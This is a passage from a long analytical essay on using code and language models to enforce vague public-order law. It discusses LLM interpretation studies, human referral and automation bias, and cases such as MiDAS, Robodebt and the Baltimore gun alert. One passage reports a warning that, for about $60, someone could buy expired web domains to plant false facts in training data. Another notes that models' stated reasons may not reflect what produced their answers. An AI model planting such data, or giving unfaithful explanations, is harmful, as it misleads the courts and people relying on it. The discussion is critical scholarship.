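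The prompts were tested on the five rules that had divided the models most, using 5,000 conversations. Disagreement was highest, or close to highest, when the models had no canon to follow. The size of the improvement varied. Many canons helped with a rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user, but only a few helped with the rule on humanity's benefit.

Allowing fewer ways of reading a rule can increase disagreement, although He and colleagues argue that in theory it can't. If ten of twelve readings give "yes" and two give "no", the disagreement is 0.65. If a court then bans eight of the "yes" readings, the remaining four split evenly and the disagreement rises to 1. Whether a canon of interpretation reduces disagreement therefore depends on which readings it removes.

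He et al. tested how five models read rules written for chatbots. Without a canon of interpretation, all five leaned towards broad readings, although they read some rules narrowly. If models read public order law in the same way, they would find "serious disruption" more often than a narrow reader would. This is only a possibility, because the study tested chatbot rules, but a police force would want to check it before relying on a model's default reading.

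Their other method was to redraft the rules, as a legislature or agency might do when a law proves unclear. A small model generated new wordings, and software kept those that produced less disagreement. They also trained a version of the model to do this with fewer changes to the text. For this part they used only one judge, a 2024 Qwen model prompted to read each rule in all twelve ways.

| Subject of the rule | Disagreement before | After |
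| --- | --- | --- |
| Torture, slavery and cruelty | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Privacy, property and association | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Freedom of thought, expression, assembly and religion | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Overall threats to humanity | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Long-term risks for humanity | 0.337 | 0.016 |

The starting figure of 0.413 is what would result if one reading in twelve differed from the other eleven in every conversation. The reductions are large, but they show only that one model became more consistent with itself, not that the five models, or five judges, would agree on the new wording.

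Some of the agreement also seems to come from changing the rule. The original rule on torture required the chatbot to "discourage and oppose" it, and the new one only forbids promoting or condoning it. A neutral account of medieval torture would satisfy the new rule but arguably not the old one. Most of the seven people who compared the two versions saw no substantial change in meaning, which is a little surprising. Greater consistency doesn't guarantee the result the rule's author intended, as He and colleagues accept. The 2023 protest regulations had a similar defect, since "more than minor" was perhaps easier to apply than "serious" but set a different threshold.

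### The case for asking a model

The best reason to use a model is that it can respond to facts nobody listed in advance. The riot code had no predicate for acting, so someone had to realise that a film crew made the battle scene lawful. A language model given a full description might well make that connection. It could also give an explanation that a court could examine.

Models may also help with tests that refer to ordinary people. *The Silicon Reasonable Person*, a paper on predicting judgments of reasonableness, notes that critics often accuse judges of relying on elite intuitions about what people think, and that surveys are too expensive for most litigants. A model that had learned how people usually react might give a court a cheap estimate of whether a scene would frighten a person of reasonable firmness. According to the University of Chicago Law School, one federal appeals judge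 has already consulted a model on whether "landscaping" in an insurance policy covered an in-ground trampoline, although the answer did not decide the case.

A model's answer may depend on how someone words the question. Katz and Zamir changed models' judgments by asking for justice instead of law, and He and colleagues did so by changing only the canon. Those instructions differ in meaning, so some change is proper. Different answers to two wordings with the same meaning would be more troubling. The evidence in *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) is fairly reassuring on this point. Different families of models gave similar answers to its legal tasks, even when the prompts and settings varied, and the models' answers differed from each other much less than people's did. A police force could also put each case to the model in several wordings and treat a change of answer as a warning.

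(The five models in He and colleagues' study often disagreed, but there was no human panel for comparison. People might have disagreed more.)

Agreement among models is less valuable if it comes from shared training. Suppose five models each answer a factual question correctly 80% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, a majority vote is right about 94% of the time. If they all learned the same mistakes from the same web pages, the vote is unanimous but still right only 80% of the time. *Generative Gap Filling* cites an experiment on questions such as whether a taco is a sandwich. On average, one person's answer was 21 to 23 points from the crowd's average. GPT-4.1 was 19.7 points away and Claude Opus 4.1 was 22.9, so these two models from 2025 estimated ordinary opinion about as well as one person picked at random.

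Defenders can reply that judges also share an education, and that people benefit from predictable decisions whatever the cause. That is a fair point about predictability, but it doesn't help someone whose case every model gets wrong.

Another concern is who influences the training. Curl, Henderson and colleagues (2025) object in *Judges Shouldn’t Rely on AI for the Ordinary Meaning of Text* that private interests shape the models. Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT Replace Judges?* reports a speaker's warning that, for as little as $60, someone could buy expired web domains and plant a false fact in the data on which models train. Using models from several companies would reduce the influence of private interests more than the risk of planted facts, because the companies may collect the same web pages.

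### Reasons and facts

A model's stated reasons may not be what produced its answer. Posner made this point in his lecture, but he also described a gap between how human judges justify their decisions and how they reach them. Models learn from the published justifications, which he calls the "official story" of law. Appeal courts already have to work with this gap, because they can review the reasons a judge gives but can't inspect the judge's mind.

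The problem is easier to test in a model than in a judge. Suppose a model's stated reason for rating the disruption as serious is that ambulances could not get through. An investigator can remove the ambulances from the description, leave everything else unchanged, and ask again. If the answer never changes, the stated reason probably didn't determine it. *Judge AI* used this method, varying the defendant's character and the precedent separately. The test takes many runs, though, and it doesn't show whether the reason is a good one.

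*Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) argues, more fundamentally, that any person or computer can produce words, but "something more" has to make those words a legitimate legal interpretation, and supporters of the models haven't plausibly explained what it is. A legislature could perhaps supply the missing authority by giving a model's answer legal effect, but that wouldn't make the interpretation any better.

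A language model depends on whoever describes the facts. This is a small problem in a laboratory, where every judge and model receives the same prepared case materials, but it would be much larger at a protest. One officer might write that "protesters blocked the hospital road for forty minutes". Another might write that "marchers took forty minutes to pass the hospital, and stewards kept a lane open for ambulances". Both descriptions could be honest, but a model given only the first would have no information about the lane.

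*Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* argues that language models struggle to judge whether statements about the real world are true, and that further training on legal texts won't help them establish whether a person was in a certain place at a certain time. If the evidence is weak, the rules on the burden of proof decide the case, and a model that simply picks the more likely story ignores those rules.

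Human judges also depend on other people's descriptions, but they usually hear at least two, and lawyers can question the witnesses. An operator could imitate part of this by giving the model statements from both the police and the organisers, but during a live event the organisers may not have time to write one.

### Checking the steps

*Closing the Loop*, a 2026 proposal by Armin Heydari and Torben Leowald, would have a language model translate the law into a formal language that extends Catala with obligations, permissions and dates. A small, separate program called a kernel then accepts or rejects the translation. If the kernel rejects it, the model gets an error report and tries again. The model explains a result in ordinary language only after the kernel has accepted it, so a mistake in the explanation can't alter the result.

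This works best where the law leaves nothing to judgement. Under German law, a one-month period that begins on 31 January ends on the last day of February, and a deadline that falls on a Sunday moves to the next working day. To check that no deadline falls before the event that triggered it, the kernel can search for a counterexample. If it can prove that none exists, the property holds for every possible date, not only for the dates someone has tested.

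For open-textured terms, the kernel checks only the structure of the argument. Heydari and Leowald use the five-factor American test for whether an activity affects commerce between states enough for Congress to regulate it. One factor is whether the activity is economic. For each factor, the model must enter "supports", "opposes" or "neutral" and write a justification. The kernel rejects an analysis that omits a factor, takes the factors in the wrong order or draws a conclusion that contradicts an earlier answer. The model still judges whether the activity is economic.

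If the kernel were applied to the four proportionality questions from *Bank Mellat*, it would send back a plan to move the march to an industrial estate if the plan never considered a less intrusive measure. It would accept a plan that considered the open lane, even if the plan was wrong to dismiss it.

Heydari and Leowald expect the checkable part of law to grow as courts decide more cases. They draw on the philosopher John Horty, who treats a precedent as a ranking of reasons. Suppose a court has held that a moped is a "vehicle" in the park because the danger its speed poses to pedestrians outweighs its recreational use. A motor scooter to which the same two reasons apply must then count as a vehicle. A child's tricycle poses no such danger, so it must not count as one. For an ambulance, there is a reason that no court has ranked, so the next court is free to decide either way.

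Precedents can settle familiar kinds of case, but new ones like the ambulance are difficult, and protesters are good at inventing them. Higher courts can also reopen settled questions. In one of the proposal's own examples, a dispute over whether a dredge was a "vessel", an appeals court treated an earlier decision about a similar platform as having settled the matter. The US Supreme Court reversed the appeals court in 2005.

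The kernel can't establish that the model translated the right law, either. Heydari and Leowald call this the specification gap, and argue that models working without a kernel have the same problem and several others. They still call the kernel's verdict a "perfect reward signal" for training models, which is an overstatement because the reward also depends on tests that people write, and a wrong translation can pass them.

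Nobody had benchmarked the full design when the proposal appeared in April 2026. The closest evidence it cites is a 2025 experiment by Kant and others on what contracts cover. A language model did better with guided translation into logic than with ordinary prompting. But when it wrote the logic without guidance, it often did worse than when it answered the question directly.

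## Which cases should go to a person, and does that help?

A coded rule or a language model can pass doubtful cases to a person, which is called referral. Officials often cite human review as a safeguard when they defend an automated system. But reviewers cost money and make mistakes, so someone has to work out which cases are worth referring and check that the reviewers improve the results.

### When referral is worth its cost

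Suppose a program estimates the probability p that a gathering meets the legal test for disorder. The police can intervene, leave the gathering alone or refer the case to a reviewer. Let F be the loss from a wrongful intervention, M the loss from missed disorder and R the loss from a referral. Assume for now that the reviewer is always right.

Intervening goes wrong when the gathering doesn't meet the test, so its average cost is (1 − p) × F. Leaving the gathering alone goes wrong when it does, so its average cost is p × M. Referral costs R either way. It is therefore cheaper than leaving the gathering alone when p is above R/M, and cheaper than intervening when p is below 1 − R/F. The police should refer the case when:

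```
R / M < p < 1 − R / F
```

If F is 100, M is 50 and R is 5, that range runs from 0.10 to 0.95.

| p | Intervene | Leave alone | Refer | Cheapest choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 95 | 2.5 | 5 | Leave alone |
| 0.15 | 85 | 7.5 | 5 | Refer |
| 0.60 | 40 | 30 | 5 | Refer |
| 0.97 | 3 | 48.5 | 5 | Intervene |

The range narrows as R, the burden of referral, increases. With these values of F and M, it disappears when R reaches about 33, and the police would then do better to decide without referral whether to intervene or leave the gathering alone.

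Reviewers do make mistakes, and R has to include them. Let c be the cost of the reviewer's time and any delay, a the chance that the reviewer wrongly orders an intervention at a lawful gathering, and b the chance that the reviewer misses real disorder. Then:

```
R = c + (1 − p) × a × F + p × b × M
```

If c is 5, and a and b are both 20%, the range for referral shrinks to between 0.42 and 0.83. This excludes alerts from the invented detector in the section on cameras, which were correct about 15% of the time. They would be worth referring to a perfect reviewer, but with one who is wrong a fifth of the time, each referral costs 23.5 on average, compared with 7.5 for ignoring the alert. Referral costs more because most of the alerts are false and the reviewer would wrongly confirm a fifth of those.

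If a reviewer confirms every alert, a is 100% and b is zero, so the cost is c + (1 − p) × F. This is the reviewer's wages plus the cost of intervening automatically.

### What the formula leaves out

People disagree about F and M. A wrongful intervention mostly harms protesters, while missed disorder mostly harms residents, shopkeepers and officers. Raising M from 50 to 500 lowers the bottom of the range from 0.10 to 0.01 without any new evidence about the gathering, so whoever sets F and M decides much of the policy. The formula also implies that enough disorder could outweigh the right of assembly, whereas the UN Human Rights Committee's presumption that an assembly is peaceful doesn't involve that trade-off.

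The Public Order Act gives officers discretion to leave a march alone even when it meets the test for intervening, so we also shouldn't assume that every decision not to intervene is a mistake.

The probability is hard to interpret for an evaluative term. A 70% probability that twelve people used violence has a plain meaning, because a better view could show whether they did. But an officer may have every relevant fact about the closed hospital road and still doubt whether the closure was "prolonged". One could read p as the chance that a court would call it prolonged. Police would find that forecast useful, but with few decided cases nobody can check whether such forecasts are accurate.

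These are reasons to distrust an exact threshold. The formula still shows that referral can be the wrong choice, and that the right choice depends heavily on how good the reviewer is.

### Sending each doubt to the right person

The formula uses one number for doubt, but the four sources of doubt described at the start need different people. An uncertain fact should go to someone who can get more evidence. If a camera shows eleven attackers and perhaps a twelfth, a reviewer looking at the same blurred image adds little, but an officer across the street may be able to see whether there is a twelfth.

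Cases that depend on a vague term should go to whoever has the legal power to apply it. For conditions on a march, that is the senior officer, not a contractor's employee in a monitoring centre.

Ambiguity is different because referring cases one by one can make it worse. If one reviewer applies "amplified" to both speeches and music and another applies it only to music, the decision about a vigil depends on who reviews it. A lawyer should choose a reading once, subject to the courts, and the programmer should apply it to every case. Until then, the program can withhold a decision in cases where the reading would change the result.

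Unforeseen cases are the hardest to refer to a person because the program may not flag them as uncertain. In the staged battle, the riot code could return true for every condition, and a threshold on p would then send the case straight to intervention. Someone outside the program, perhaps an officer at the scene or one of the actors, has to notice the mistake. Letting people start a review themselves, as baseball teams do when they challenge a call, can help catch such cases. An agency can also send reviewers a random sample of the cases that the program classifies as clear.

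People can only challenge a decision if they know about it, though, and an automated system can make that surprisingly difficult.

### Michigan's fraud findings

From October 2013 to August 2015, the US state of Michigan used a computer system called MiDAS to look for fraud in unemployment insurance. Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* describes the procedure, drawing on court documents and interviews with lawyers. MiDAS compared employers' records with claimants' records and flagged discrepancies. It then sent a questionnaire to an electronic mailbox on the benefits website, which many recipients had no reason to check, and allowed ten days for a reply. A letter accusing the person of fraud followed. After a 30-day appeal period, the system began taking money from wages and tax refunds.

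One claimant, Martin, had a part-time job that paid her every two weeks. Northern Express reports that she halved each payment and declared the result as her weekly income. Her employer reported what she had actually earned each week, and MiDAS classified the discrepancy as fraud. It took her a year and a half to clear her name, and she learned the details of the accusation only at the end.

The state later reviewed many of the findings, so we can roughly compare those the computer made alone with those in which staff had some part. Michigan Building Trades Council's *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) gives the counts for the fully automated cases. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives the figures for the others, from when their review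 was about half finished.

| | Computer alone | Some staff involvement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Findings reviewed | 22,427 | 14,454 |
| Findings reversed | 20,965 | 6,872 |
| Share reversed | 93% | 47.5% |

Cases with staff involvement had an error rate about half as high, though 47.5% is still very bad for accusations of fraud. We can't credit the staff with the whole difference, because the cases weren't assigned at random and the staff may have received a different mix. The agency also doesn't explain what "some level of staff involvement" meant. It might have been a proper investigation or just a click.

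In 72% of the reversals, or about 4,950 cases, the agency had averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter and treated the result as evidence that they had worked in weeks for which they claimed benefits. Someone who earned $2,600 in the last four weeks of a 13-week quarter would appear to have earned $200 in every week. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice. Staff who checked the quarterly figure could not have spotted the error, because the figure didn't show when the person had worked.

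New information changed the outcome in most of the remaining cases. In 15% of the reversals the agency managed to contact the claimant and learned something it had not known, and in 7.5% it used information that had arrived after the original decision. (A reversal didn't always prove that the claimant was honest. The agency reversed the averaging cases unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, which employers were often reluctant to do.)

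University of Michigan (2024) gives the 93% figure as the error rate of the system and puts the number of people wrongly accused at about 40,000. But according to the agency, 40,000 was the number of people in all the cases under review, and it upheld just over half of the staff-assisted findings it had checked by May 2017. Government Technology reports that the agency acknowledged about 20,000 false accusations from the period of full automation, which fits the counts better.

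Michigan stopped making fully automated fraud findings in August 2015 and left the decisions to trained staff. People who sued waited nearly nine years for a $20 million settlement.

### Robodebt

Australia made a similar mistake with averages on a larger scale. In 2015 it began a scheme, popularly known as Robodebt, to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. The scheme compared the income people had reported to the benefits agency with their annual income in tax records.

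Entitlement depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax records often gave only a total for the year. The scheme estimated fortnightly income by dividing that total by 26, the number of fortnights in a year. Suppose that a benefit pays 500 Australian dollars a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar of income above 100 dollars. Mia has no work from July to December, truthfully reports no income, and receives the full benefit for those 13 fortnights. In January she finds a job and stops claiming. She earns 2,000 dollars a fortnight until June, so her income for the year is 26,000 dollars.

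| While Mia was claiming (invented figures) | Real income | Averaged income |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Income per fortnight | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | A$500 | A$50 |
| Apparent overpayment per fortnight | A$0 | A$450 |
| Apparent debt over 13 fortnights | A$0 | A$5,850 |

The numbers in the tax record and the arithmetic are all correct, but the debt is false because averaging moves half of Mia's income into months when she had none. Averaging is safe only for people with steady incomes, and people who claim benefits for part of a year are unusually likely to have incomes that vary.

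Averaging would have done less harm if officials had treated the result as a reason to investigate. Before the scheme, compliance staff could ask an employer for payslips when the figures disagreed. Under Robodebt, the agency asked the recipient to explain the discrepancy, sometimes for work done several years earlier. If the person didn't reply or no longer had the payslips, the system could use the average and raise a debt. The law required the government to prove that a person owed money, but in practice people had to prove that they didn't. The program that treats Anna's unasked question about her mask as a "no" has the same fault, except that here the agency did ask, often too late for anyone to find the answer.

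In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that it had no lawful basis for a debt it had raised against one recipient, Deanna Amato, because an average could not establish what she had earned in a particular fortnight. In July 2023 the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging of this kind did not comply with the law. It also found that Scott Morrison, the minister who took the proposal to Cabinet, had allowed Cabinet to be misled, a finding he rejected.

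By then, the government had agreed to refund what it had collected. In approving a first settlement in 2021, the Federal Court found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least 1.76 billion Australian dollars from about 433,000 people and recovered about 751 million. That settlement added 112 million in compensation. In September 2025, after lawyers used evidence from the Royal Commission to reopen the case, the government agreed to pay another 475 million.

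From 2017, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which heard appeals against government decisions, reviewed some of these debts and set aside several because averaging didn't prove the money was owed. The department didn't challenge the rulings in a higher court, but it kept averaging, so the rulings helped only the recipients who had appealed.

### Why reviewers agree with machines

Under the usual plan for automated enforcement, the software raises an alert, and a person reviews it and decides whether to act. A well-known weakness of this plan is automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

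Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, studied this question with a simulated flying task. Some people had a computer aid that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. The aid was very reliable but not perfect, while the instruments were always correct. When the aid failed to mention an event, people who had it were more likely to miss the event than people who didn't. They also followed some of the aid's wrong recommendations even though the instruments contradicted the advice.

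*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the research and concluded that the effect occurs in experts as well as beginners and that neither training nor instructions can prevent it. Much of this research comes from aviation and similar fields. A police reviewer who sees false alerts all day may develop the opposite habit and dismiss every alert, which would raise b in the formula instead of a.

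Time pressure makes checking harder. Fussey and Murray (2019) observed six of the Metropolitan Police's trials of live facial recognition, in which software compared passers-by with a list of wanted people. Officers had to assess each match before the person walked away. Of 42 matches, they dismissed 16 as not credible and tried to stop the other 26 people. They lost four in the crowd, and 14 of the 22 they stopped were the wrong person.

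The officers in this trial reviewed the matches critically, rejecting more than a third, but nearly two-thirds of the stops were still mistaken. Face recognition has improved since 2019, so the figures are a poor guide to how often the software errs now. They do show that a conscientious reviewer can remove many errors and still leave most of the resulting stops wrong.

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), the legal scholar and data scientist Ben Green surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on human oversight of algorithms in government. By oversight he means a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular decision, such as a judge choosing whether to follow a risk score. Most of the policies assume that people can catch an algorithm's errors. He argues that the vast majority of the evidence suggests they can't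 do so reliably.

His second argument is political. If a government may use a doubtful algorithm as long as a person makes the final decision, the promise of oversight helps to get the algorithm approved without fixing it. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the junior official who failed to step in. On this view, a reviewer who can't do the job is worse than no reviewer, because without one the government might have had to justify the algorithm on its merits.

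That last step is harder to prove than the first because it depends on what governments would have done without the promise of human review, and Michigan automated its fraud findings without making that promise. But human review is prominent in arguments for these systems. The Comité d'évaluation, for example, introduces France's video analysis as an aid to decisions and in no case a substitute for people. That description may be accurate, but it doesn't show how well people use the aid.

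Green would still allow both human judgement and algorithms in government. He proposes that an agency should first explain in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, and produce evidence that the planned form of oversight works. The public should then be able to review the agency's case, and the agency could not use the algorithm without democratic approval. An algorithm that violates fundamental rights would fail at the first stage, however many people the agency hired to oversee it.

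### A gun alert in Baltimore County

The human response is the more instructive part of an incident at a school near Baltimore, often described as a machine mistaking a snack for a gun. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) explains that Omnilert software searches images from more than 7,000 school cameras for objects that look like firearms. The district's safety staff review each alert. If they validate it, they notify the police, and if they cancel it, nobody should take further action.

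On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was outside Kenwood High School with three friends after football practice, holding a bag of Doritos.

| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 7:04 pm | Omnilert issues an alert |
| 7:05–7:06 pm | Two school safety officials and a police representative review it and cancel it |
| 7:17 pm | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
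| 7:23 pm | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

Officers, some with guns drawn, ordered the four boys to their knees and handcuffed them. They found no weapon.

At least two sets of people had checked the image before the principal acted. Omnilert's own staff saw it first. A company spokesperson, whom CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school* quotes, said that the image closely resembled a gun and that the staff verified it and forwarded it within seconds. The second check, by the district's safety team, reached the right answer in about two minutes. (A later report, CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system that mistook Doritos bag*, seems to place the cancellation after the search. By the official timeline it came 17 minutes before the first officer arrived.)

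The correct decision did not stop the response because the principal had also received the alert, which the district says it sends to administrators only for awareness. According to the Baltimore Banner's account of an investigation by Maryland's Inspector General for Education, the principal opened the alert from a text message, followed the link to the video and enlarged the image. The cancellation arrived as another text, which someone zooming in on a phone could overlook. The principal told investigators that she noticed it only after she had watched the video, tried to reach the safety staff and spoken to the police.

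The students have since sued the school system, the police and Omnilert. WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police after AI system mistook chips* reports their claim that the principal "overrode" the cancellation, which would be much more serious than missing a text message. They also claim that the officers had the picture but didn't look at it before drawing their guns. No court has ruled on either claim.

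The complaint states that the alert carried a confidence rating of 90%, according to International Business Times UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*. For someone deciding whether to send armed officers, 1% is a much better estimate of p in the referral formula than 90%, because the Inspector General found that fewer than 1% of the thousands of alerts since 2023 had required anyone to call the police. WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response* reports that the lawsuit treats the other 99% as false positives. This may overstate the software's errors, since an alert for a police officer's holstered pistol would be correct and still need no response.

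Even when an alert has only a 1% chance of being a real gun, referral is justified in schools. With R at 5, it has a lower expected loss than ignoring the alert as long as the loss from a missed gun is above 500, or five times the loss from a wrongful intervention. Few people would set the loss from a missed gun lower than that. In January 2025 a student at Antioch High School in Nashville, which also used Omnilert, shot another student dead in the cafeteria. The same 1% is a strong reason not to send police before anyone has looked at the alert, because intervening has an expected loss of 99, compared with 5 for referral.

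The Nashville shooting also shows a limit of this kind of review. The system raised no alert because the cameras had no view of the gun, as the company's chief executive explains in Futurism's *Company Behind AI School Surveillance System in Major Trouble*. A reviewer who sees only alerts can correct false alarms but cannot catch an event the software missed.

### What a reviewer needs

These cases suggest that a reviewer needs independent evidence, time, authority to refuse and a record of reasons. The support for some of these needs is stronger than for others.

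The Michigan case best supports giving reviewers independent evidence. A weekly wage breakdown or a conversation with the claimant could overturn a finding that looked sound on the quarterly figures. The Baltimore reviewers got the answer right without a separate source, but they only had to recognise an object in a picture. To decide whether force was unlawful, a reviewer will usually need to speak to someone who was at the scene.

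Whether reviewers have enough time depends on how many alerts they receive as well as how difficult each one is. The Baltimore team took up to two minutes per alert. At that pace, the two alerts a minute during the Cannes film festival would have needed four people working at all times. The Comité d'évaluation also found that the value of the French system depended on having enough staff to handle its alerts. An agency that can't hire enough staff should send fewer alerts and accept that it may miss more events.

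A reviewer with authority to refuse must be able to stop the process. The Baltimore reviewers formally had this authority, but the alert stayed on other people's phones. Fifteen people had received it, ten of them in the police department. WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* also reports the Inspector General's finding that the school system loses control of the notifications once the police are involved. Omnilert now says that "a canceled alert must stay canceled". Sending the alert only to the reviewers until they have decided would be the surest way to achieve this. The Inspector General recommended a review of how many people receive alerts, a single app in which everyone sees them in the same format, and training twice a year. The app would address the overlooked text more directly than the training would.

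Under Robodebt, the tribunal's authority covered only the case before it, so it could cancel a debt but could not make the department stop averaging. Officials inside the agency had even less power. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, told the Royal Commission that she had warned senior officials about false debts in 2017. The scheme continued for more than two years afterwards.

The argument for recording reasons is mostly indirect. Reasons don't make a reviewer right, and people can write a plausible explanation for a decision they reached by accepting the system's output. But Michigan's published figures don't show what its staff did, so nobody can now say how much of the difference between 93% and 47.5% was due to them. In Australia, tribunal members correctly recorded why averaging failed. The department read their reasons and kept averaging, and few other people could learn from them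 because the tribunal did not normally publish decisions at that level. Reasons are therefore most useful when they go to someone who can correct the system and when outsiders can read them.

An agency can also test its reviewers directly by mixing staged events and known false alarms into the ordinary flow of alerts. It can count how often reviewers confirm the false alarms and dismiss the staged events, and put those rates into the formula as a and b. This is fairly easy when the correct answer is known, as with a toy pistol. Nobody has a set of correct answers for "serious disruption", but the agency could have two officers assess the same marches separately, without seeing the software's verdicts or each other's, and have a second pair assess them after seeing the software's verdicts. If the second pair agree with the software much more often than the first pair do, they are probably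 deferring to it.

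## Should unclear law be enforced automatically?

Human review adds little if the reviewer defers to the software, and overruling it may introduce new mistakes. Some lawyers conclude that enforcement needs fewer human decisions. They argue that automation would treat similar cases the same way, let people know in advance what the law forbids, and leave officers less room for prejudice. These arguments are strongest where the law is unclear, because officers and judges have the most room to differ there.

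How convincing these arguments are depends on what the software does. At a march, it could send an alert that a street is too crowded, recommend that the officer in charge change the route, or carry out a coercive act. A coercive act uses the state's power against a person, such as by fining a marcher or locking a gate across the road. Mistakes are more serious here because a marcher can't ignore a locked gate the way an officer can ignore a mistaken alert.

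Hartzog and colleagues similarly divide automated enforcement into surveillance, analysis and action, and suggest that automating one stage creates pressure to automate the next. Cameras collect more footage than staff can analyse, so the police buy software to analyse it. The software then finds more offences than officers can pursue, so automatic fines begin to look sensible.

An automated alert can also lead to coercion when people act on it, even if no later step is automated. Vagle's *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability* describes how officers arrested Angela Lipps at her home in Tennessee in July 2025 after AI linked her to a bank fraud case in North Dakota. She spent more than five months in jail before a judge dismissed the charges.

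### Like cases and shared mistakes

Standards tend to produce uneven results. Bernstein (2025), in *The Rule of Law's Lack of Rules*, criticises the US Supreme Court for relying on judge-made standards, because they give lower courts so much discretion that outcomes are often inconsistent. Protesters can face the same problem. If an officer in Leeds restricts a march that will block a road for forty minutes, and an officer in Bristol leaves a nearly identical march alone, the Leeds marchers have a fair complaint. If both forces used the same program, it would treat the two marches the same way.

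But both forces would also share the program's mistakes. *The Automated State* (2024) cites a case from Arkansas, where an algorithm set disabled people's hours of home care. Colin Lecher reported for The Verge in 2018 that the system handled cerebral palsy incorrectly and miscalculated hundreds of people's hours. An assessor who misunderstood cerebral palsy would have harmed only her own clients. *The Automated Administrative State* (2020) describes similar failures in other American benefits systems, where programmers had built in wrong rules, more often by mistake or inattention than on purpose.

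Suppose 100 officers each assess ten marches a year, and each officer has a 10% chance of misreading a new provision in a way that makes all ten decisions wrong. On average, they get 100 of the 1,000 marches wrong. A single program with the same 10% chance of misreading the provision has the same average, but it gets either all 1,000 wrong or none. If every force uses that program, a misreading is also harder to notice, because there are no disagreements between officers to suggest that somebody has misread the law.

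Automation can make a shared mistake easier to correct, since one change to the code fixes every later case, but only if someone finds the mistake and wants to fix it. Australian officials kept using Robodebt's averaging for years despite repeated warnings. A word like "prolonged" has no agreed correct answers, so people may never notice that a threshold is too strict.

It can also be hard to say which cases are alike. *Code-Driven Law* (Hildebrandt, 2020) distinguishes consistency from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's idea of integrity, which requires a decision to fit the rest of the law and the principles behind it. If the Bristol marchers planned to keep a lane open for ambulances and the Leeds marchers didn't, the officers may have been right to treat the two groups differently, but a program with no field for the lane would miss that difference.

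### A command for every situation

The second argument is that people should be able to find out what the law requires before they act. Casey and Niblett (2017) make the most ambitious version of this argument in *The Death of Rules and Standards*. They expect that legislatures will no longer need to choose between rules and standards. A legislature would state its goal, and machines would translate it into a huge catalogue of "microdirectives", each a specific command for one situation. A person facing a legal choice would receive the relevant command in time to obey it.

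Eliot (2020), in *Robustness and Overcoming Brittleness of AI-Enabled Legal Micro-Directives*, quotes an example of a driver with twelve years' experience whose dashboard shows a limit of 51.2 miles per hour on a rainy Tuesday at 3:27 pm. The command is as clear as a rule and fits the circumstances as a standard would. In Kaplow's terms, the driver no longer bears the cost of working out what driving "reasonably" requires. Some laws already adjust automatically in a simple way. Eliot also quotes McGinnis and Wasick on US tax brackets, which Congress tied to inflation in 1981 so that it wouldn't have to keep changing them.

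Weber (2023) describes an even stronger prediction, the "legal singularity", in which anyone could enter the facts of a planned action into an algorithm and learn how the law applies to it. A march organiser might welcome this, because at present she has to guess what an officer will consider "serious disruption". Under Casey and Niblett's scheme, she might get an instruction on her phone to reopen the eastbound lane by 2:40 pm.

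That command would be precise, but it would depend on a value judgement that people dispute. Suppose a program decides how long marchers may block a road. Let t be the length of the closure in minutes, and let each minute be worth b to the marchers. A longer closure catches more people and delays each of them for longer, so let the harm to everyone else be c × t². The program looks for the closure with the largest net benefit:

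```
net benefit = b × t − c × t²
best t = b / (2 × c)
```

If c is 1, the marchers get 20 minutes when b is 40 and 40 minutes when b is 80. Traffic data can help to estimate the delay, but no data can establish how much a minute of protest is worth compared with a minute on a stationary bus. Two programs with the same data and correct arithmetic could therefore give the organiser different commands.

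Casey and Niblett accept that people must set the law's broad objectives. Klass, in *Tailoring ex Machina*, doubts that this is enough. He is criticising a related proposal by Omri Ben-Shahar and Ariel Porat for laws that differ from person to person. That proposal would require legislators to specify a law's goals and the weight of each in advance, then hand the work to computer scientists and statisticians. Klass argues that lawmakers don't know enough to do this. They revise their goals, and sometimes abandon them, as they find out what achieving them would involve.

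The best reply is that officers already weigh protest against traffic without writing anything down. Publishing a value for b would at least let people dispute it. This is a real advantage if the legislature sets the value and can change it, but a much weaker one if a supplier chooses b and treats it as a technical setting.

People may also change their behaviour to get a better command. In *Incentive Problems in Personalized Law*, Barry, Hatfield and Kominers (2021) imagine a liver patient who starts drinking because a personalised queue would treat him sooner if his condition worsened. If a program allowed larger marches to block roads for longer, organisers would have a reason to exaggerate their numbers.

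Computers could instead help people predict how courts will apply standards. Law & Liberty's *Rules, Standards, and the Era of Computation* argues that better legal search and prediction make standards less uncertain. The organiser could get a forecast of what a court would think of a forty-minute closure, and the court would remain free to disagree. In one study of the US Supreme Court, legal experts predicted 59% of decisions correctly and a computer model predicted 75%. An organiser might find advice with the model's accuracy useful, but enforcing its predictions automatically would conflict with the court's view in a quarter of cases.

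### Less room for prejudice

The third argument is that human judgement is often flawed. Ben-Shahar (2022) grants that only a human judge can look a defendant in the eye, but points to extensive evidence that bias, politics and cognitive limits often distort judges' decisions. Police officers at a protest have the same weaknesses and less time to decide. They may judge a march by its cause, which a program with no information about the cause can't do.

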